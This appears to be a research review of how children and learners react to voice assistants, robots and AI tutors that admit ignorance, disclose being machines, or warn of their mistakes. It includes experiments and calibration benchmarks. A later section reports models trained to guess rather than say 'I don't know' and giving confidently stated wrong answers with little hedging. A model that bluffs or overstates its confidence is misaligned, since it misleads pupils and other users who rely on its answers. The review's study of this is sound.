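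The results for answerable questions also may not extend to plain admissions of ignorance. A speaker that says it is impossible to know how many keys a piano has is wrong, because anyone can count them, so children were right to reject it. Saying "I don't know how many keys a piano has" would have been honest, and children might have judged it more kindly.

The children also never heard a hedged answer. One speaker claimed to know something exactly or "definitely" and the other declined to answer, whereas an AI tutor can give a rough estimate and explain why it is uncertain. A child who dislikes getting no answer might be satisfied with "Nobody has counted them, but there must be many trillions." Older students seem to value such candour more. In Ozturk and colleagues' study of chatbot building, students aged 14 to 18 said their trust depended on a chatbot acknowledging its limits.

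### When a real device fails to answer

At home, children usually have one device to ask. For *Hey Google, Do Unicorns Exist?*, Lovato, Piper and Wartella (2019) gave a Google smart speaker to 18 families with a child aged 5 or 6 for at least two weeks. Of the children's 924 questions, the device transcribed 89% correctly but fully answered only half, and it declined to answer 22%. In a dissertation of the same name, Lovato (2019) studied 40 families with children aged 5 to 8 and also found that the device answered about half of the children's questions.

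Most of the questions the device declined were awkwardly worded, lacked some detail or asked for something it could not handle. One 6-year-old asked whether squirrels like pumpkins and was told that they don't particularly. When she asked why squirrels eat pumpkins if they don't like them, the device replied, "Sorry, I don't know how to help with that." Her question was sensible, and a person could have attempted an answer. Unlike the speaker in the experiment, this device did not say why it didn't know, so she could not tell whether the answer was unknown, missing from the device's sources or available if she asked in another way.

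Despite this record, 15 of the 18 children called the device trustworthy at the end of the study, while 11 called it smart. Lovato and colleagues did not ask what the children meant by "trustworthy", and some may have meant that the device was friendly or safe. *Why kids don't trust Alexa*, however, reports that children found voice assistants less trustworthy when the assistants answered "I don't know" to questions about Santa or the tooth fairy. To find out whether such replies lower trust, researchers would need to compare children who hear them with children who don't, or measure trust before and after.

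Many children respond to a failed question by trying to say it better. In *Children asking questions*, Yarosh, Thompson and colleagues (2018) observed 87 children and 27 adults using three speech interfaces that people controlled behind the scenes. Participants had to reword a question before they could get an answer, and many of the children needed help. According to *Of Children and Artificial Intelligence Agents*, a blog post about the study, the children were aged 5 to 12, and most spoke louder or replaced a word with a synonym. They needed several attempts to succeed, partly because voice assistants gave few clues about what had gone wrong.

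Preschoolers can be patient even when a device gives no clue about what is wrong. In *Why Doesn't It Work?*, Cheng, Yen and colleagues (2018) gave 14 children aged 3 to 5 a tablet game in which they had to say "quack" to a cartoon duck. The recording software accidentally stopped the game from picking up their voices. In 107 recordings, the children repeated themselves 79% of the time and changed their volume 63% of the time. They sounded frustrated in only 23% of the recordings and asked a parent for help in six. Parents sometimes concluded that the microphone or the game was broken, but no child tried to find a technical fault.

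The game kept prompting the children to quack but never reacted when they did, which is different from saying that it did not know something. Still, the study suggests why a young child might misunderstand a device that says it does not know. A child who is used to being misheard may mistake "I don't know" for a request to speak up, and repeat a question that the device cannot answer.

Older children are more likely to move on. Oranç and Ruggeri (2021), in *Alexa, let me ask you something different*, invited children aged 3 to 10 at the Berlin Zoo to ask Amazon's Alexa whatever they liked. Forty-three succeeded, asking about seven questions each on average. For the average child, 52% of the replies were relevant and correct, 22% were statements that Alexa did not know, 17% were irrelevant and 9% were hard to understand.

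After a good reply, children of all ages tended to keep asking the same type of question. After a poor one, older children were more likely than younger ones to change the type of question or the topic, for example from nature to language, or from asking for a fact to asking about Alexa itself. Oranç and Ruggeri suggest that the older children had concluded that "if Alexa doesn't know, she doesn't know".

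That reading is plausible, but the data don't fully support it because the analysis grouped admissions of ignorance with irrelevant and confusing replies. An older child may have changed the subject after "I don't know" because she recognized a limit, or after an irrelevant reply because she had grown tired of the device. Girouard-Hallam and colleagues cite this study as evidence about children's frustration, but Oranç and Ruggeri recorded how the questions changed and did not measure the children's feelings.

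After the conversation, the children were also asked about Alexa's abilities. On a scale from 1 for untruthful to 3 for truthful, the 39 children who rated its truthfulness gave it an average of 2.85. The average rating for intelligence was 2.59. The children had just heard Alexa fail on nearly half of their questions, so a device's obvious gaps do not necessarily make children think it dishonest. However, nobody had asked for their opinion before the conversation, and a child could reasonably consider a device truthful because it admits what it does not know.

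Moving on helps only if the child finds a better source. In Goldstein and colleagues' interviews, children who chose a platform said 73% of the time that if they got stuck they would try something quite different, such as asking a person or taking a break. These children were imagining the situation, and most were older than the children in the home studies. A 5-year-old who hears "Sorry, I don't know how to help with that" may need a plainer instruction, such as "Try asking a grown-up" or "Say that again more slowly", before she can act on the admission.

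## Live experiments with robots that tell children what they lack

Telling a child that the robot she is playing with cannot think and does not know she is there reveals much more than a voice assistant's "I don't know," which discloses a single gap. Caroline van Straten and her colleagues in Amsterdam have tested how such statements about a robot's nature affect children who meet a robot in person. The robots followed scripts, and the researchers measured how children felt about the robots, not whether they believed what the robots said.

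### An adult who explains the robot

van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities*, tested 144 children aged 8 and 9 at Dutch primary schools. Each child spent about 12 minutes with a Nao robot, which asked about her favourite colour, mimed sports for her to guess, told a story and danced. An experimenter sat with them and interrupted 14 times.

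With half of the children, she used the interruptions to explain what Nao lacked. After Nao asked about colours, she said that "robots don't have favorite things". Later she said that Nao could not be happy or sad, imagine what children were thinking, or care about losing a game. To demonstrate Nao's limits, she also had the child answer "pizza" when Nao asked about fries and pancakes, and Nao could not handle the answer. She turned Nao to face the wrong way, and it carried on regardless.

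The other children heard 14 remarks of almost the same length about other things, such as soccer on television or dragons in fairy tales. Nao's own words were identical in both groups, so neither the robot's behaviour nor the interruptions can explain the results.

A different adult then asked the children to rate statements about Nao from 1 ("does not apply at all") to 5 ("applies completely"). The last column of the table gives the effect size, the share of variation in ratings that depended on which remarks the child had heard.

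| What the statements measured | Heard unrelated remarks | Heard what Nao lacks | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nao is alive | 2.95 | 1.79 | 32% |
| Nao thinks, chooses and has feelings | 3.53 | 1.60 | 69% |
| Nao is like me | 2.74 | 1.89 | 26% |
| Talking to Nao felt like talking to a person | 3.78 | 3.46 | 3% |
| Trust | 4.33 | 3.89 | 8% |
| Closeness | 3.89 | 3.75 | 1% |

Trust fell by 0.44 points, or a little under 0.6 standard deviations. Closeness, which covered whether the child saw Nao as a friend and felt comfortable with it, fell by 0.14 points, which could be due to chance. Children who had heard about Nao's limits still rated both fairly high.

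The largest effect is the least surprising, because the children rated whether Nao could think for itself soon after an adult told them it couldn't. A second questionnaire, worded less like the adult's explanation, also showed a large effect (54%). But when children placed Nao on a nine-point line from human to machine, the explanations moved the average only from 5.0 to 6.0. Many children apparently accepted that Nao had no thoughts or feelings without concluding that it was simply a machine.

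The children who heard the explanations also varied more in how much they trusted Nao, with a standard deviation of 0.94, compared with 0.53 in the other group. Some may have lost a good deal of trust and others none, but the other group's ratings were bunched near the top of the scale and had less room to vary.

van Straten and colleagues offer two interpretations of the fall in trust. Children may have come to think of Nao as less kind and honest in general. Or they may have felt that Nao had been hiding something, since it had chatted about favourite colours and left the adult to reveal that it had no favourites.

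### An operator in plain sight, and a robot that gives facts about itself

The experimenter told children that the computer inside Nao determined what it did, but she did not tell them that an assistant was controlling it remotely. Most of the children did not notice. Kory Westlund and Breazeal (2016), in *Transparency, Teleoperation, and Children's Understanding of Social Robots*, had already proposed studying how knowing about the operator affects children.

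*The wizard and I* (2022) reports such a test with 168 children aged 7 to 10. Some of the children could see that a person was controlling the robot, Nao. Independently of this, Nao described itself to some children but not others. Seeing the operator made Nao seem less autonomous and less humanlike, and hearing the self-description made it seem less similar to the child. Neither changed children's trust in Nao or their closeness to it.

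The self-description was probably not a disclosure of limits. In *On sharing and caring*, van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2022) define self-description as sharing factual information about oneself. In that study, for example, Nao told children that a company in Japan had made it and that people could set it to speak English, French or Chinese. A child can learn these facts and still think that Nao has feelings. *The wizard and I* even lists self-description among the practices that may encourage children to see robots as social beings with minds.

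*On sharing and caring* also tested a robot that talks about its weaknesses. At an Amsterdam science museum, 293 children aged 7 to 10 each asked Nao eight questions from a sheet. Nao answered half of them with neutral facts and the other half with confidences about its mechanical troubles ("I usually don't talk about this, but…"), for example that its motor could overheat and that the researchers would replace it if it began to malfunction. Average trust was nearly the same in both groups (3.98 with confidences, 3.97 with facts), as was average closeness (3.50 and 3.54).

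Both groups heard Nao talk about being a machine, so the experiment cannot show whether such talk changes trust compared with saying nothing about it. Some children also doubted that Nao was really confiding in them, pointing out that many other children were taking part or that robots can't decide what to tell people.

Admitting a weakness can make a robot more appealing. Van Straten and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a robot told some children that it could not hear well. Those children were more eager than the other children to befriend robots that had trouble hearing.

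### A robot that says what it lacks

In 2020, the researchers had an adult give the explanations because they thought children would find her more credible than the robot, and that a robot explaining its own lack of self-awareness would seem self-aware. *Transparent robots* (2023) reports an experiment in which a robot gave the explanation itself. The robot told some of the 276 children, aged 8 to 10, that it was a machine and lacked human psychological capacities, but did not tell the others. Children who heard this trusted the robot less and felt less close to it.

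Children who heard the disclosure saw the robot as less humanlike, and a further analysis found that this statistically accounted for at least part of the fall in both trust and closeness. Seeing the robot as less similar to themselves helped account for only the fall in closeness.

| What the child saw or heard | Children | Trust | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adult explained what Nao lacks (2020) | 144, aged 8–9 | Fell (effect size 8%) | No clear change (1%) |
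| A person openly controlled Nao (2022) | 168, aged 7–10 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Nao gave facts about itself (2022) | The same 168 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Nao confided its weaknesses instead of giving neutral facts (2022) | 293, aged 7–10 | No clear change (under 1%) | No clear change (under 1%) |
| A robot said that it was a machine and lacked human capacities (2023) | 276, aged 8–10 | Fell | Fell |

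### Why the results differ

Trust varied most consistently with what children were told about the robot. It fell in the two experiments in which children heard that the robot lacked a humanlike mind, and did not clearly change when they learned only about its operator, manufacture or mechanical problems. A possible reason, given in the 2020 paper, is that children can believe that people built and control a robot and also that it has a mind, so facts about its machinery need not affect their view of its thoughts and feelings.

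Trust fell in 2023 even though the robot described its own limits. This is evidence against the idea that children in 2020 thought Nao had been hiding something, because a robot that describes its limits is not hiding them. The result makes it more likely that children simply trust a robot less when it seems less like a person. However, the two experiments also differed in other ways.

Sample size may explain why closeness fell in 2023 but not clearly in 2020. The 2020 data are compatible with anything from a fall of 0.38 points to a rise of 0.10. If the true effect were a fall of a quarter of a point, an experiment with 144 children would miss it nearly half the time, and one with 276 children would miss it only about one time in five. Sample size is a poor explanation for why *The wizard and I* found no clear change in trust, because an experiment with 168 children would detect a fall in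 trust as large as the one in 2020 about 19 times out of 20.

The amount of explanation could also matter. The adult in the 2020 study used about 500 words, repeated her point in many forms and showed children Nao's failures. None of the experiments varied the number of reminders, so they can't show whether a single sentence would have had the same effect.

It is also unclear whether a robot must seem less humanlike for trust to fall, or whether trust always falls when a robot seems less humanlike. In *The wizard and I*, seeing the operator made Nao seem less humanlike but left trust unchanged. The 2023 analysis also has a weakness common to analyses of this type. The researchers controlled which children heard the disclosure, but not how humanlike each child then found the robot, so something else could have influenced both that impression and the child's trust.

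All the children were at least 7. *Child–robot relationship formation* (2020), a review of 86 articles and conference papers, found that younger children were more inclined to see robots as humanlike. A preschooler might therefore have more to unlearn, or might ignore the explanation.

### Earlier attempts to demystify robots

In earlier studies, explaining how a robot worked had seemed to change little. *Encounters with Kismet and Cog*, by Turkle, Breazeal and colleagues, describes how 60 children, mostly aged 8 to 13, met two research robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2001. Kismet was an expressive head with rubber lips and false eyelashes, and Cog was a humanoid upper body that copied people's arm movements. After children had played with Cog, one of its developers explained its mechanics and let each child control it.

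The children went on treating the robots as "sort of alive". Turkle and colleagues report that most showed little interest in how the robots worked and that some resisted hearing about it. When a robot failed to respond, children often made excuses for it or tried again more gently. But this was an exploratory study with no comparison group, so a modest effect like the effect on trust reported in 2020 would have been hard to detect.

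The 2020 paper summarizes a study by Bumby and Dautenhahn that had a similar result. Children who watched people program a robot and heard how it worked still said that it had feelings and free will. They gave these answers in group discussions, where one child's opinion could sway the others.

In *Effects of Framing a Robot as a Social Agent*, Kory Westlund, Martinez and colleagues varied how an adult introduced a robot to children. Twenty-two children aged 3 to 7 met Tega, a fluffy robot that an experimenter controlled remotely. Another adult introduced it to some children as a friend ("Make sure you tell your new friend how to play, okay?") and called it "the robot" and "it" with the others ("You are going to play a game with it").

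The introductions made no difference to the children's answers about Tega. Across both groups, 74% of the children said the robot could think, and all the children said it could be happy. Their smiling, talking and goodbyes did not differ reliably between the groups either.

While looking at funny pictures together, children who had been introduced to Tega as "the robot" spent 46% of the time watching it, compared with 34% for those introduced to it as a "friend". During one of Tega's turns in a later sorting game, the "robot" group watched it 20% of the time and the "friend" group 49%. Kory Westlund and colleagues suggest that the "robot" was more of a novelty at first, and the "friend" more of a conversation partner later. They proposed these explanations after seeing the results, and they had compared many behaviours, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

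The lack of other differences is just as uncertain. With groups of about 11, the experiment would detect an effect as large as the fall in trust in 2020 only about a quarter of the time. Calling a robot "it" is also a much weaker message than saying it has no feelings. The experiment suggests that a small change in wording does not greatly change how young children see a robot, but it does not show that explicit disclosure has no effect.

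### What a lower trust score means

CORDIS's *Future friends*, the European Union's summary of the Amsterdam project, notes that transparency about a robot being a machine can reduce trust. However, the experiments do not show that children become more careful about what robots tell them.

The 2020 experiment used the Amsterdam group's four-item scale of interpersonal trust, which covers honesty and keeping secrets. A child who has just learned that Nao can't think may rate it low on keeping secrets because she doubts that it can understand one. She may also decide that honesty doesn't apply to machines. Neither judgment shows whether she would believe Nao on a factual question, such as how many moons Saturn has.

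Children also had no opportunity to show calibrated trust, because Nao did not give them a mix of right and wrong answers to believe or reject. If Nao's facts were usually right, losing trust in them would be a mistake, and if they were usually wrong, even a score of 3.89 out of 5 could reflect too much trust. Telling children that Nao is a machine, like giving them a general warning, could at best reduce trust that is too high overall.

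*On sharing and caring* also shows that these scores can change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Nao asked half of the children a question, such as "How old are you?", after each of four replies. Their trust averaged 4.09, compared with 3.85 among the children it asked nothing (an effect size of 3%). They were also more likely to think that Nao understood their thoughts, and this belief statistically accounted for much of the difference in trust. Nao was following a script, so their trust seems to have risen because of a misunderstanding.

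Other experiments give conflicting hints about whether children would doubt a robot's factual claims after hearing what it lacks. In Pesch and Koenig's study, preschoolers still believed a woman's factual claims after she broke a promise, which suggests that interpersonal trust can fall without affecting belief. But in Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi's study, older children were more likely to believe a robot that supposedly had a mind than one that supposedly had only emotions, so hearing that Nao can't think might make them doubt its claims.

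A direct test of whether disclosure helps children calibrate their trust would need four groups. Children would meet either an accurate or an inaccurate robot, and half of the children in each case would hear what the robot lacks. Disclosure would have helped if it reduced belief mainly in the inaccurate robot, whereas an equal reduction for both robots would mean it had only made children more sceptical.

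### Whether to weaken the attachment

Some people would welcome these disclosures for making children less attached to machines, even if they do nothing for calibration. One argument is that the attachment rests on deception. In the London Review of Books (2006), Sherry Turkle described an old woman whose son had chosen to stop seeing her and who felt that Paro, a robotic seal, understood her. Turkle objected that Paro "understood nothing" and that such robots win people over with cues like eye contact. The 2020 paper quotes principles for responsible robotics by Boden and colleagues, who say that designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users and that a robot's "machine nature should be transparent". Some critics also fear that friendships with robots could damage children's friendships with one another.

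A more practical concern is that a child who thinks of a robot as a loyal friend may tell it secrets that its makers could store. None of the 14 explanations in 2020 covered whether Nao recorded anything, so a child who became less willing to trust it with a secret was not responding to information about privacy. Telling children plainly who can hear the recordings would address that risk more directly.

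Others argue that attachment can benefit children. Pearson and Borenstein, quoted in the 2020 paper, hold that robots cannot promote children's welfare effectively without "some degree of bonding". Social robots might keep children company in hospital when no person can be there. In *Authenticity and Co-Design*, Boulicault, Phillips-Brown and colleagues say robots like Tega could help widen access to good early education, though they stress that this is only a possibility. On this view, a disclosure that makes children feel less close to a robot might also make it less useful as a companion or teacher.

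Collins objects that people use "deception" and "vulnerability" without defining them, and argues that believing a robot is alive may have benefits. Other writers compare social robots to stage magic. The comparison works only if the audience knows there is a trick, and it is doubtful that a 4-year-old who thinks her robot is sad knows this.

The 2020 results suggest that children can stay attached to a robot after their beliefs about it are corrected. Most children who heard the explanations no longer thought that Nao had thoughts or feelings, yet on average they still felt close to it. The deception argument is much weaker if a child likes a robot while knowing what it is. *The next best friend* (2021), van Straten's doctoral thesis, concludes that transparency changes how children relate to robots to some extent but does not prevent relationships altogether. Van Straten told the University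 of Amsterdam that children might therefore enjoy the benefits of these relationships without anyone "deceiving" them about what robots can do.

The 2023 experiment complicates this hopeful view, because children felt less close to the robot when it explained what it lacked itself. This could harm or benefit children, depending on what the attachment does for them, but these experiments did not measure their learning, well-being or friendships with other children. The children also met the robots only briefly, whereas the hopes and fears are mostly about robots that children live with.

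Honesty with children about robots does not always have to be justified by its effects. In *Child-Robot Collaborative Problem-Solving and the Importance of Child's Voluntary Interaction*, researchers in Spain told children at the start how people had programmed the robot and would control it from a hidden station, simply to avoid deceiving them. But the explanation has to match what the robot can do. The adult in 2020 could truthfully say that Nao only had sentences about fries and pancakes. A robot with a modern language model can talk about pizza too, so the same explanation would mislead a child.

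Van Straten has also asked whether child-robot relationships are desirable, and suggests that children might be less inclined to befriend robots that look more mechanical. If so, designers could reduce attachment without making a friendly-looking robot repeatedly tell children that it has no feelings. But a mechanical appearance alone may not be enough. The 2020 paper cites research in which children attributed similar psychological traits and intelligence to a humanlike robot and a mechanical-looking one.

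## Classroom experiments with AI tutors that warn of their own errors

A classroom AI tutor is more likely to carry a general warning that it can make mistakes than to explain that it has no feelings, as the robots in Amsterdam did. In classrooms, researchers can also record what pupils do after reading a warning, such as how often they ask for help, instead of relying on ratings of trust.

### A fox that can make mistakes

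Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, studied 252 students aged 12 and 13 at a secondary school in Tokyo. The students practised solving pairs of linear equations with a computer tutor that gave hints and feedback through a fox-shaped character called Maddox. They used it for 15 minutes in each of two lessons and encountered three methods of solving the equations.

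Each time the tutor, Maddox, introduced a method, a message popped up. The researchers randomly assigned 12 students in each of the seven classes to read that "Maddox can make mistakes" and that they should "think critically about the guidance you receive!" The others read, "Please read Maddox's messages carefully!"

Maddox never made a mistake. The researchers wrote all its hints in advance, without a language model, so the two groups used the same tutor and differed only in the message they saw. The table gives the averages for each step of a problem.

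| Outcome per step | Warned | Not warned | Chance of a gap this large if the warning had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints requested | 1.09 | 0.75 | 2% |
| Error rate | 0.49 | 0.46 | 61% |
| Time spent (unit not stated) | 1.60 | 1.36 | 39% |

Students who saw the warning asked for about 45% more hints than those who saw the other message, a difference of roughly a third of a standard deviation. The evidence is weaker than the p-value of 0.02 suggests, because the researchers compared three outcomes, and a strict correction for that would require a p-value below 0.017. Unlike the other message, the warning mentioned mistakes and urged students to think critically, and either could have prompted the extra requests.

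Students who ask for more hints aren't necessarily judging them better. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that students may have doubted a piece of feedback and wanted another hint to clarify it, or that the warning may have made them less sure of themselves. They also raise the possibility of help abuse, in which students click through hints to get the answer instead of working it out. A student who doubts Maddox learns little by asking Maddox again, because she needs another source or her own calculation to check a hint. The extra requests may therefore show more reliance on Maddox than suspicion of it.

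The experiment could not have shown better calibration, because every hint was correct and students who believed them all were right to do so. It does not show better learning either. The students took a pre-test, but cancelled classes kept many of them from taking the post-test, and the paper reports neither set of scores.

These students used the tutor's hints more, which weighs against the worry that a warning will put pupils off a useful tutor. They might have reacted differently if Maddox had then made a real mistake. In Flanagan and colleagues' word game, most children stopped following a partner after it was wrong twice.

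### Doubt in every answer

Adults often miss a chatbot's mistakes even when they have a reason to look for them. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) planted factual errors in a chatbot that taught introductory statistics. *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens News, 2025) reports that 177 college students and adult learners could press a button under each reply to report a problem and earned a small bonus for doing so. They also had an online textbook and search engines.

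On average, the learners had about a 15% chance of reporting an error by the chatbot. Those who encountered errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% for those who did not. Some checked a reply only when it conflicted with what they already knew, which does little to help a beginner. Learners who trusted the chatbot less were better at reporting its errors.

*Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, a later study by the same team (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), tested a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty and one that gave shorter answers. The learners were probably adults again, because Li's 2025 dissertation on the same line of research, *Towards the effective and responsible use of imperfect NLP-generated learning content*, describes its participants as adult learners.

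Learners adopted fewer wrong answers from the chatbot that always sounded unsure, but the effects on learning were mixed. The researchers conclude that designers need to make the uncertainty signal more credible and keep learners engaged even when they stop using the chatbot.

This chatbot always expressed doubt, which worked like a general warning. Learners may therefore have believed fewer answers, both right and wrong, like the child in the opening example who accepts half of them at random. To find out, researchers would need to report how many right answers learners rejected as well as how many wrong ones they accepted.

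Shorter answers helped learners detect errors that involved a logical fallacy, but did not lead them to use other resources more. A faulty step in an argument is presumably easier to see when there is less text around it, while a false date or number is not.

### High school students, unsure robots and AI labels

*Sense and Sensibility* (2025) varied how sure a social robot seemed about particular answers. Forty high school students discussed questions with the robot, which argued for the wrong answer on two easy ones. Thirty students sided with it both times, nine did so once, and one never did. Students with more experience of language models were less critical of the robot's arguments. On the other questions, students did better with the robot's help than they would have done alone.

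The students agreed with the robot's correct answers more often when it seemed certain than when it seemed uncertain, so teenagers can respond to signs of doubt about a particular answer. But because the answers were right, those signs made students less likely to accept correct information. A stronger test of whether showing doubt is useful would have the robot sound unsure while arguing for a wrong answer.

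Other disclosures tell pupils that AI produced a text, without saying whether it is likely to be right. Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested such labels with 60 students at a high school in Henan, China, in *See, trust, and interact*. They randomly assigned the students to see AI-generated news and comments with no label, a simple label or a detailed one, and they used both eye tracking and questions to study the students' responses.

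The simple label made students pay more attention to AI bots and trust them more, but it reduced their trust in news and their willingness to share it. The detailed label reduced engagement overall. It slightly lowered trust in conversations and strongly reduced news-sharing. Light internet users benefited most from simple labels, while detailed ones did more to increase heavy users' trust in AI and their technical understanding.

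These differences are tentative because each group would have had only about 20 students, even before the researchers separated light from heavy users. The fall in trust in news is not evidence of calibration either, because true and false AI-generated stories would carry the same label.

### How adults read disclaimers

A disclosure might increase trust by making a system seem honest. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, found hints of this in a survey of 52 people, most of them highly educated and many of them young adults. They rated short paragraphs on finance, medicine and AI, with or without a disclaimer. In written comments, some said they took the AI disclaimers as a sign of honesty or self-awareness. One felt more confident in the information because the AI seemed to know its limits.

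The survey's ratings do not show how common this reaction is. Participants rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.26 when a banner appeared above the text and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer, so the question was evidently a poor measure of influence. The placement of the disclaimer had no statistically significant effect.

If pupils reacted like the people who left those comments, a warning could increase their interpersonal trust in a tutor and lead them to believe its wrong answers too. This seems less likely in young children. In Birch and colleagues' experiments, even 7- and 8-year-olds did not reliably give speakers credit for hesitating with good reason. Nobody has shown when children start to see a chatbot's disclaimer as honest.

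*Disclosures & Disclaimers*, by Bo, Kumar and colleagues, reports an earlier university experiment that measured behaviour as well as opinions. In spring 2024, computer science students in Canada used a tutor that ran on GPT-4, an older language model. The 199 students who completed the assignment first answered a difficult database question alone, then revised their answers with the tutor's help. For some students, chosen at random, each of the tutor's replies ended with a reminder to check its accuracy.

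The tutor often gave poor advice. When students revised their answers, they lost an average of 0.10 marks out of 1 but became more confident, by almost one point on a seven-point scale. Those who saw the reminders lost 0.05 marks, compared with 0.14 for the others, a gap that would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Those who saw the reminders also wrote longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words compared with 22.

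The two groups' trust ratings did not differ significantly. A reminder may therefore affect what students do without changing how much trust they report, but the evidence is weak. Bo and colleagues recommend disclaimers as a low-effort measure but caution that the effect may wear off.

None of the students mentioned the reminders in their comments. Some wanted citations they could follow, or a confidence percentage for each answer. Such a percentage would help only if it were usually lower for wrong answers.

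### Why a wrong answer may carry no hedge

A model's stated doubt may be unreliable because training can discourage the model from saying "I don't know." *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words* (Wineburg and Ziv, 2025) describes a paper by OpenAI researchers that attributes many false answers to developers scoring "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer.

Suppose a right answer scores one point and anything else scores zero. If a model has no information about the answer to a four-option question, a guess scores a quarter of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Over 1,000 such questions, a model that always guesses scores about 250 points and gives about 750 wrong answers. If each wrong answer lost a point, the same guesses would score about -500. Guessing would then raise the expected score only when the model was more likely to be right than wrong.

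Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's wording reveals that it is guessing in *Wrong with Confidence*. They put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each question had a complete version and a version missing an essential detail. For example, they asked which tribe Geronimo led, and then, "Of which tribe was this chief?"

When the detail was missing, the models asked for it or declined to answer 34% of the time. When they did answer, 52% of their answers were wrong, compared with 39% for the complete questions. They hedged 27% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22% of those to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

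One reason the smart speaker in Lovato and colleagues' study did not answer some of the children's questions was that they lacked details. A child who hears "Sorry, I don't know" at least learns that something went wrong. If a tutor guesses the missing detail instead, the child may have no sign that it has answered a different question.

Across both versions, the models hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. The table applies the results to 100 attempted answers.

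| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with a hedge | 11 | 6 | 17 |
| Answer without a hedge | 33 | 50 | 83 |

A pupil who successfully checked every hedged answer would catch 11 of the 44 errors. If she assumed that unhedged answers were correct, she would believe the other 33. Many of the questions were tricky or specialized, so a tutor might make fewer errors on ordinary schoolwork, but a lower error rate would not by itself make its hedges more informative.

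Hedges were even less useful in *MRI-Eval* (2026), a test of specialist knowledge about medical scanners. Across 5,460 written answers from four models, hedging did not reliably predict which answers were wrong.

### Asking a model how sure it is

A tutor could instead ask its model for a percentage, as some of the Canadian students wanted. Several measurements from 2026 show that these percentages can be informative, but their quality varies widely between models.

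ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability that each answer was right. They graded the models with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A model that is 90% confident scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower is better. Guessing among four options and honestly stating 25% confidence gives an average score of 0.1875.

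The best two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer (0.105). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, and five of the 15 models did worse than honest guessing. Within each family and generation, the larger model scored better, so a company that chooses a smaller model for a children's product may get less reliable confidence estimates.

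Some questions were about information the models had no access to, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The models often gave their answers to these questions a probability of 25%, which shows some ability to identify guesses. A tutor that told the child about this uncertainty would come closer to virtuous ignorance than one that simply named a colour.

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) compared six companies' flagship models on questions about invented financial documents. Sánchez gave the models either only the documents they needed or the same documents among many irrelevant ones. The table shows the results for two of the models when their stated confidence was at least 90%.

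| Model | Documents | Average stated confidence | Share of answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol | Only those needed | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol | With irrelevant ones | 98.4% | 81.4% |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 | Only those needed | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 | With irrelevant ones | 93.5% | 88.9% |

GPT-5.6-sol's confidence was at least 90% for every answer it gave from the smaller set of documents, so a pupil could not have used it to tell most of the right answers from the wrong ones. Fable 5's confidence was close to calibrated on that set but somewhat too high when it had to search through irrelevant documents. The automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong because of their wording, so both models may have been less overconfident than measured.

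A model can be badly overconfident and still assign lower confidence to the answers that are more likely to be wrong. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimated its chances of solving each of 87 open mathematical problems. Its estimates averaged 61.7%, but it solved 10.3% of the problems. Still, it solved 4 of the 17 problems it gave at least a 75% chance, compared with 5 of the other 70.

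A tutor's percentages could therefore be useless as literal probabilities but still help a pupil decide what to check first. However, these problems were far harder than schoolwork, and the model predicted its success before trying them, so a tutor's confidence in a finished answer might not follow the same pattern.

Turning a percentage into words can introduce another error. Researchers writing in Fortune (2026) report that even with advanced reasoning, a model's words do not always match the underlying probabilities. A pupil told that an answer is "likely" may therefore think it more or less certain than the model's own figures suggest.

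### What a tutor could do about its mistakes

Having children's tutors express doubt about particular answers is still a proposal. *Sense and Sensibility* recommends that robots use their voices and facial expressions to show less certainty when information may be unreliable. This could mislead pupils if the doubt is misplaced, so designers should first test their own model on the kinds of questions pupils ask, and repeat the test whenever they change the model.

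Researchers could test this with the tutor in Tokyo by giving three groups of students the same hints, some of them wrong. One group would see no warning, another would see the pop-up, and for the third, Maddox would sound unsure mainly when a hint was wrong. If the third group followed fewer wrong hints than the others without rejecting more right ones, Maddox's unsure tone would have improved their calibration. A mathematics test afterwards would show whether they also learned more.

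A tutor could also suggest a way to check its answer. Suppose it gives x = 4 and y = 1 as the solution to x + y = 5 and x − y = 1, but with low confidence. It could tell the pupil to put both numbers back into both equations. The first equation holds because 4 + 1 = 5, but the second fails because 4 − 1 is 3, not 1. The pupil can then see that the solution is wrong without having to trust the tutor or anyone else.

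For facts that a pupil cannot work out, the tutor could point to a particular page in a textbook. Sánchez similarly argues that, in professional work, each claim should lead to evidence that a reader can open and check. None of these experiments tested whether such instructions make pupils check more often or more successfully. Having a textbook is probably not enough, since the adults learning statistics had one and still missed most of the chatbot's errors.

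Some direct evidence supports shorter answers, though it probably comes only from adults and covers only errors of logic. Shorter answers would be easy to test with pupils.

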